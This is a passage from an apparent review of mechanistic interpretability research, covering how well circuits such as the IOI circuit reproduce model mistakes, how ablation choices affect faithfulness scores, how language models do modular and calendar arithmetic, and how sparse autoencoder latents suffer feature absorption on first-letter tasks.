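| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidate names, guessing at random would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. The circuits reproduce fewer than half because they systematically give the right name where the model does not. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces the most, but it has 16 times as many connections as the ACDC circuit.

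The researchers repeated the test with activations from prompts containing three different names, a procedure called resample ablation. Wang and colleagues' circuit now reproduced 40.6% of the model's mistakes, but its agreement on the model's correct answers fell to 91.2%. The improvement is doubtful because a circuit that makes more mistakes of every kind will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

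The docstring task shows why both numbers are necessary. In this task, a four-layer model without MLPs reads a Python function and has to name the next argument in its documentation. The model gets 35% of prompts wrong. For an eight-head circuit found by hand, switching from averages to resampling narrowed the gap between the two kinds of agreement from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mostly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. An EAP-IG circuit reversed the gap, with 69.4% agreement on mistakes and 65.6% on correct answers. Lower agreement on mistakes is therefore not inevitable, though this circuit still disagrees with the model about a third of the time.

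The rarity of mistakes among the search prompts can't be the only reason circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. The researchers checked this with tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, many of which have high error rates. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the search prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched only 54.4% of its wrong answers, compared with 80.3% of its correct ones. On IOI, giving mistakes half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on mistakes from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

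Mistakes might also be hard to reproduce because they are close calls, where a slight disturbance flips the answer. To control for this, the researchers paired each mistake with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin, within 0.1 logits. For Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, the gap between correct answers and mistakes only fell from 84.3 points to 80.1. On the science questions, it often shrank much more. One circuit for Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of mistakes. Close calls thus explain much of the gap on some benchmark tasks but very little of it on IOI. The control provides little evidence about subtraction, because only 20 of 56 mistakes had a suitable partner.

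### What the IOI circuit leaves out

The researchers then looked for the missing parts of Wang and colleagues' circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one position in the sentence, for a small set that would reproduce more mistakes without losing many correct answers. They chose 63. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points.

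Two controls make it unlikely that the additions just degrade the circuit. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes. Biasing the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, until it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit, reproduced 20%. The extension also increased agreement with the model on both correct answers and mistakes under resample ablation, which the search had not used. On another 5,200 prompts, however, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, exceeding the researchers' limit of 0.5.

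Much of what the added heads contribute is information about the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit did not. For these, the researchers replaced the object information reaching the added heads with that from a prompt about a snack, which restored the right name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects how strongly the circuit suppresses the repeated name, although the three-step algorithm gives the object no role.

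*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. The researchers combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations and ranked the million pairs by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The worst cases for indirect object identification (IOI) often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspected that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The dataset has only eight objects, so the pattern may be broader than romance. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs drew their replacement activations from the same function, which had an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the prompt didn't contain it. The circuit for the "war lasted from 1741" task did much better,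 and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

The original IOI circuit is compact partly because it covers the usual case and leaves out the exceptions. It has 26 nodes. Accounting for mistakes, which occur on fewer than 1% of prompts, adds another 63, and a quarter of the mistakes remain unexplained. The resulting 89 nodes are still only 2.5% of the available head-position pairs, so the model's behaviour on this task may well have a fairly small explanation. But most of the 89 nodes have no agreed role, and they are much harder to keep in mind than the original circuit's seven classes of head.

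### How the ablation shapes the result

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit under several reasonable procedures. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages at particular positions. But Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as connections between heads, so the most literal test keeps exactly those connections, and the median score on it was well over 100%. Resampling generally gave lower scores than using averages, and ignoring token positions also generally lowered scores. The researchers point out that some of these results would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to choose different connections.

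A tiny transformer shows why no single ablation procedure is correct. Researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, which suggests that it belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value from another prompt, which is identical, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing gives the right circuit if the task includes working out the position, and resampling gives the right one if it doesn't.

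The same choice arises in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Averaging activations across prompts preserves what the prompts share, so the resulting circuit only has to select between names. It leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name next.

Scores on single prompts varied even more, with faithfulness on some IOI prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes such extremes mostly to the formula, which divides by the strength of the model's own preference. When that preference is very weak, a small discrepancy produces a huge ratio. The paper also found that the discrepancy itself was usually smaller on those prompts. This is a good reason to disregard the most extreme scores, but it doesn't account for the model's mistakes that circuits fail to reproduce. Those results are based on counts of answers instead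 of ratios, and on IOI they hold after controlling for prompts where the model's preference was weak.

The ablation method can also mislead researchers choosing between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same automatic method. They tested whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score (here, the lower KL divergence) also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts. Across four language-model tasks and four methods, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The average loss with resampling ablation was one or two percentage points, so most of these errors would do little harm. The loss could be much larger with zero ablation. Among circuits for the "1741" task that the researchers had made by swapping components in and out, the score favoured the worse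 circuit in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replaced signals, which the remaining components still receive as input. A circuit can score well because it works with these replacements, even if it doesn't resemble what the model normally does. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits for 100 wrongly ranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some successes are unsurprising, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

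### New brackets, languages and answer labels

All of these mistakes occurred on the kinds of prompt that researchers used to find the circuits. Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test, because an explanation may omit something that matters only for those inputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences such as "{[]}". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head computes where to attend by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, which researchers often compress to a few dimensions to plot and interpret them. Friedman and colleagues ran the model with compressed vectors in place of the originals. With four dimensions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar bracket patterns. On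 new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the compressed version often gave different answers.

The researchers made another simplified model, in which the head attends only to its single highest-scoring token. It matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on sequences nested more than ten deep, so someone who relied on it would have expected too much of the real model. An eight-dimensional version made the same kinds of mistake as the original at shallow depths, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, but made different kinds beyond depth ten, a difference that again did not show up in success rates.

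Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer models on Java functions, then compressed one attention head at a time and tested the models on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The compressed models matched the original models' correct predictions less often in the new languages than in Java. Agreement did not drop in this way for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

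The drop was small for spaces and Java keywords, and largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Compressing one head, which appears to be an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This is a problem for the study of test tasks, because the simplified account generalised worst on exact copying, the sort of algorithmic behaviour that researchers prefer to study.

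Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had found something similar in Chinchilla, a much larger Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. Standard methods worked at this scale. The researchers identified 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that write the answer, and copying only these components' activations from another prompt recovered most of the performance on that prompt's answer. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output.

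Lieberum and colleagues could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that the three dimensions stood for "Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts:

- Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and nor did removing the introductory sentence.
- With random letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the penalty for giving the right letter a low probability).
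- With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The internal vectors for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D but were shorter. So the heads seem to track position in a list, but they also depend on the particular letters. Testing only new punctuation would have made the "Nth item" explanation look general. Some other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, which suggests that good benchmark performance can come from a mixture of general and specific mechanisms.

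### Does a circuit have to explain failure?

One could argue that none of this counts against a circuit. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, and the model hasn't identified it when it names the wrong person. On this view, some other mechanism causes the mistakes by interfering.

The reply is reasonable for a claim about which components are enough to produce right answers. It fits the automatically found circuits badly, because all three methods in the IOI table searched for a circuit that matched the model's whole output distribution, whether the model was right or wrong. The circuits still didn't account for most of the model's mistakes.

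The model uses the same heads when it succeeds and when it fails, but with different inputs. When the researchers passed the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads in the extended circuit to the name movers in the original one, those name movers produced the model's wrong answer in 120 of the 137 cases. S2 hacking is similar, in that the isolated circuit does better than the model because it lacks an input that makes the model perform worse. Researchers can't predict when the model will succeed from an account of success that omits these inputs.

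Knowing the mechanism behind a model's correct answers can nevertheless help predict its mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks that included symbol manipulation, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model's activations contain the intermediate values that the mechanism depends on. On unfamiliar inputs, predictions from features with a causal role in the behaviour were better than those from features chosen without regard to their causal role. An incomplete circuit could therefore still help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but explaining why the model chose "Courtney" would still require the part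 of the explanation that involves the bone.

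## From modular addition in small networks to arithmetic in language models

Findings about arithmetic ought to transfer well from small networks to language models. The rules of arithmetic are exact, the right answer never depends on incidental details such as which object someone gives away, and researchers have described one small network's method of modular addition with a set of formulas. If transformers tend to learn that method, a language model that works out "six months after August" might use it too.

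### Addition by rotation

The formulas come from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. It memorised those first, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it answer the others correctly, a delay known as grokking. By then it had learned the following method:

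1. Turn each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The network's input layer stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. Add the two angles. The attention heads and the MLP do this with the standard trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score every candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
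4. Do this at several frequencies and add up the scores.

A clock face is a smaller example, with 12 positions 30° apart. To add 9 and 5 at frequency 1, place 9 at 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 at 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. But 1 and 3 score almost as well, so the network needs another frequency to separate 2 from its neighbours. At frequency 5, each step is 150°, which puts neighbouring numbers far apart.

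| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With 113 positions, the strongest wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency, so extra frequencies matter even more. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

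The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made performance significantly worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later confirmed that the explanation satisfies a set of formal axioms. The task is also finite, so researchers can run all 12,769 inputs, leaving no untested variant on which the explanation might fail. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that their analysis had taken a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

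### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add modulo 59. A transformer with ordinary attention learned the method described above, which they called the Clock. A transformer with attention fixed to weight all tokens equally learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

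Both methods place the numbers on circles. The Clock then multiplies sines and cosines, whereas the Pizza averages the two points. On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies on the line through 1 and 7. So does the midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock, such as 8 and 6, or 11 and 3. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on.

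The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 4 and 10 (which make 2) and 5 and 11 (which make 4) have the same midpoint, the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which falls to zero for opposite numbers. When the researchers kept only one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. That network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

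Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention they kept and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods. Wider networks needed more attention before they learned the Clock. Many networks learned neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular number representations, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. So a network's perfect score on modular addition doesn't show which algorithm it uses, and the textbook solution may not be the usual one.

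Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They treated all the neurons that contribute to one representation as a single object and compared hundreds of circuits. They conclude that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations. The disagreement is partly about how finely to divide algorithms. The coarse description (numbers become angles, and angles add) may well cover both networks, but identifying which sums are fragile still requires knowing whether the score shrinks for opposite numbers.

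The periodic method also appears within a slightly larger task. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small model that has to look up the values of variables before adding them. The inputs to the neurons in its second layer closely match the sum of two cosines that the theory predicts. But this is still a small model trained specifically to do modular arithmetic, whereas a language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text.

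### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, so it seems suited to using the Clock algorithm. August, the eighth month, would be at 240°. Adding six months would add 180°, giving 420°, the same angle as 60°, which is February's position.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. They tested questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, along with plain addition of numbers up to 100.

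They first located where the model does the addition. For each task, they trained a procedure to find a small set of directions that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, copying their contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time on the three cyclic tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. The model therefore combines the two inputs in layer 18. But a circle of answer months appears at the final token only in layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it in the calculation.

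Patching between tasks then showed what layer 18 computes:

- **From addition to months.** Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February", whatever the question was. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. For all three cyclic tasks, the success rate was at least 40%.
- **From months to addition.** Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should produce 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, if 114 also counts as a success. (The model sometimes added a spurious hundred, perhaps because questions about months never involve the hundreds digit.) The patch never produced the name of a month. It also kept 9 and 21 apart, although both correspond to September, so at this stage the model has not yet reduced the sum to a month.

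Layer 18 represents the sum as Fourier features. Probes trained on ordinary addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum at different periods were reliable for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods fit the decimal system rather than the cycles of 7 weekdays, 12 months or 24 hours. The same probes also found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 when the model answered questions about weekdays, months and hours.

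Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's MLP, perform most of this computation. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons that write mainly to the directions encoding the answer to addition problems. By the same criterion, they selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28. Ablating the 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating every other neuron in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

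The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The period-2 group encodes that this is even, the period-5 group encodes that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the period-10 group encodes that it ends in 2. Groups with longer periods distinguish 22 from 12 or 32. The period-2 group has just two neurons, and ablating them shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

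The model's mistakes support this account. If it rotated around the circle of months, crossing from December to January would be no harder than any other step. In fact almost all the mistakes occur when the sum passes the end of the cycle:

| Task | All questions | Sum within the cycle | Sum beyond the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
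| Hours | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

When the model gave a wrong answer to a question about months, patching its state into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, the model may compute 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert it to June. Feucht and colleagues did not study how this conversion works, though it causes most of the mistakes.

The support from steering comes with more caveats. The researchers used the probes from ordinary addition to set the model's internal representation of the sum in a question about months to a number they chose, and the answer changed to the corresponding month. But they had to scale the steered components to ten times their normal size. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation in the model. Such a strong intervention also provides less evidence about how the model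 normally behaves.

The form of representation transferred from the small network to Llama, since both store numbers as sines and cosines at several periods. Addition in the task's own cycle did not transfer. A prediction based on the small network would have been that Llama uses a rotation with period 12 and has no special difficulty at the end of the year. Much more transferred between tasks within Llama, where questions about months share neurons with ordinary sums and even the probe directions carry over. These findings come from one language model and from questions that count forwards. Nobody has yet checked whether they hold for questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July".

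The model's representations of the months do form a circle, but the model doesn't calculate with it, at least in this case. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) urges similar caution about weekdays. Mentioning a time of day moves the representation of "Wednesday" slightly around the weekday circle, which could mean that positions between two days represent the hours between them. But in the paper's steering experiments, the model did not appear to use any information about the time from this movement.

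### Trigonometry or a bag of heuristics

Researchers also disagree about how language models do ordinary addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work into studies that find an algorithm and studies that find a collection of rules of thumb.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, belong to the first. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They propose that the models represent a number by nine quantities: its size, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a helix because it combines a line with circles. They tested it by replacing GPT-J's activations for a number with the helix approximation. In the best layer, patching in the real activation raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 6.13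 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes GPT-J's calculation as a version of the Clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. However, the experiments did not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines the Clock. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and the paper allows that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix does not explain everything the model does with numbers, since it did worse than the statistical summary used for comparison on multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0.

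*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) belongs to the second camp. It examined single neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the logits of all the answers that fit their pattern, and the model outputs 158 because it fits the most patterns. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to a recognisable pattern of this kind. Ablating all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on the sums that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other sums.

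These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the answer is even implements a rule of thumb on its own, but it is also part of a Fourier feature with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's important neurons are periodic in the two numbers and their sum, and many of the patterns Nikankin and colleagues found are remainders, which are also periodic. The 28 neurons in Llama fit both descriptions, because each responds to a simple pattern, and the neurons that share a period together produce a vector whose angle gives the sum's remainder when divided by that period.

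The two accounts disagree about how reliable the method is. A true algorithm should work for every pair of numbers, while a bag of heuristics can have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues have the better evidence here because they examined the failures. Wrongly answered prompts had slightly more matching neurons than correctly answered ones, but those neurons raised the right answer's logit less. Some neurons also fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right, which is hard to reconcile with accurate use of the Clock algorithm. The list of heuristics therefore seems more useful for predicting mistakes, while the trigonometric account is the better summary of how the components work together.

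Both studies used only numbers that the models read and write as single tokens. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into separate digits, so they need further steps to combine the digits. Both papers say their conclusions might not hold for such models.

### Why periods of 2, 5 and 10 recur

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that the presence of Fourier features in many models is, on its own, very little evidence that the models share a mechanism. They measured how strongly the representations of the numbers 0 to 999 vary with each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older kinds of language model and simple word embeddings. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

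A peak does not guarantee that the model can use the information. Suppose a model places each number on a line at position A × (last digit) + B × (number of tens). With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at 3, 3.01 and 3.02, well away from numbers that end in 4. With A = 1 and B = 2.3, they are at 3, 5.3 and 7.6, mixed up with numbers that end in 5 or 7. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases, because the average positions for successive last digits are the same distance apart. But a simple probe can read off the last digit only in the first case. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work.

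They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text. A probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored about 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had the higher peak. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn in proportion to how common each number is, the transformer's peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance. Moving whole sequences of numbers into unrelated passages reduced the score to 29. Usable features therefore come largely from the contexts in which people write particular numbers.

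Models can also learn these periodic features from arithmetic alone, depending on how the tokeniser divides numbers. In nine-digit addition with three digits to a token, the model must compute each answer token as a sum modulo 1000, including any carry. Long addition therefore contains modular addition, and models trained on it developed clear features with periods 2, 5 and 10. Models trained on sums that fit in one token did not develop them consistently. When numbers were written in base 15, the periods became 3, 5 and 15.

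This may explain why Llama adds months in base 10. In the models trained on text, probes for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, so training on ordinary text seems to do little to develop the features a model would need to add directly in cycles of 7 or 12. It also limits what we can conclude from the recurrence of Fourier features, since two models may share them because they learned from similar text, even if they use them differently. The findings about Nanda and colleagues' network and about Llama are better supported, because in both cases the researchers also showed that intervening on the features changed the output.

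### The same sums in words

Writing "44 + 22 =" as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" is a smaller change than replacing numbers with months. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models from six families on 2,000 problems in four formats, a broader test than Rai and colleagues ran with their addition variants. Each problem involves adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits each.

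For each format, the researchers estimated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for its own answer over its answer to the same problem with the signs reversed. They called the top 1% of neurons the circuit. Because they used the model's own answers, they could find a circuit even where the model is usually wrong. The table gives the median accuracy across models, the average overlap with the numeric circuit (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either), and the correlation between a model's overlap and its accuracy.

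| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation across 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10, not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the numeric and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. That is far more than chance would produce (about 1%), but most of each circuit is different. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate. But thirteen models is a small sample, and several come from the same family, so they are not fully independent.

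The researchers also found that how strongly a problem engaged the numeric circuit predicted whether the model would solve it. The correlation was positive and significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. To check that the circuit influences the answer, they patched its activations. Patching tended to have more effect on problems the model solved. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was significant in 32.

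Failure was easier to predict than success. When a problem in words barely engaged the numeric circuit, the model almost never solved it. When the problem did engage the circuit, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. Some of this asymmetry is expected because the model usually fails on Italian problems, so a prediction of failure there is usually correct. The asymmetry would also fit a circuit that is necessary but followed by steps that can go wrong. On questions about months, for example, Llama often gets the addition right but the conversion wrong.

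Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer can use a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uncertainty explained slightly more of the variation in correctness than the circuit did in English (11.9% against 11.0%), and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). The circuit still added some information in all three languages, and it matched or beat probes that the researchers had trained on 2,000 labelled numeric problems. But when they derived the circuit only from numeric problems that Llama had answered incorrectly, it predicted almost nothing about the other formats.

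De Varda and colleagues do not claim to know what their circuits compute, so shared neurons are not yet evidence of a shared algorithm. They also measured each circuit only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of the answer. A number written out in words may take several tokens, and a model can get the first one right but make mistakes in later ones, which their measurements do not cover.

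## First-letter features and the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

Identifying a word's first letter is another standard test task, but researchers use it mostly to test one of their own tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is useful only if its latents mean what their labels suggest. If a latent labelled "starts with S" fails to activate on some words that start with S, a latent labelled "deceptive answer" may fail to activate on some deceptive answers, which would be much harder to notice.

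First letters make it easy to find cases where an SAE latent fails to fire on a word it should detect. Spelling determines the correct label for every word, so researchers can label a model's whole vocabulary without annotators or borderline cases. A linear probe can also read the first letter from the model's residual stream. If the probe correctly classifies a word as starting with S but the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, the information was in the activations and the SAE put it somewhere other than that latent.

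### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and ended with a word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at this final word and trained a probe for each letter. Then they searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, for the latent that best matched each probe.

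No SAE did as well as the probes. When an SAE had few active latents per token, its letter latents tended to have high precision (most words they fired on started with the letter) but low recall (they missed many words that did). SAEs with many active latents tended to have low precision but high recall.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looks like a good "starts with S" detector, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short", a word the model can spell and the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the S probe (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's), but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 normally would.

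Ablation confirmed that the model uses this contribution. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect on the answer than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction before ablating it. They call this absorption, meaning that the latent for a specific concept has taken over part of the function of the latent for a general one. A researcher who labelled latent 6510 from the texts that activate it most strongly would not see that it fails to activate on "short".

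### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose s and t are perpendicular directions of length 1, where s stands for "starts with S" and t for "short". The activation for "snake" contains s, and the activation for "short" contains s + t. The table compares two possible pairs of latents.

| | Latents s and t | Latents s and (s + t)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on "snake" | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
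| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their activity. The SAE only has to learn to switch off the general latent when "short" appears. This works because "short" always starts with S, so the two directions can share a latent without causing errors elsewhere.

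Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one rule so that a feature present in 5% of inputs occurred only alongside a feature present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing on those 5%, as in the table. This reduced the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 per input. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

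Nothing in the argument is specific to spelling. It should apply whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

### From one word to a standard score

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Find the main latents for each letter. An SAE may have separate latents for "l" and "L", so add another latent whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
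2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much every latent contributes to the model's preference for the right letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most influential latent is at least slightly aligned with the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
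5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number the probe classified correctly.

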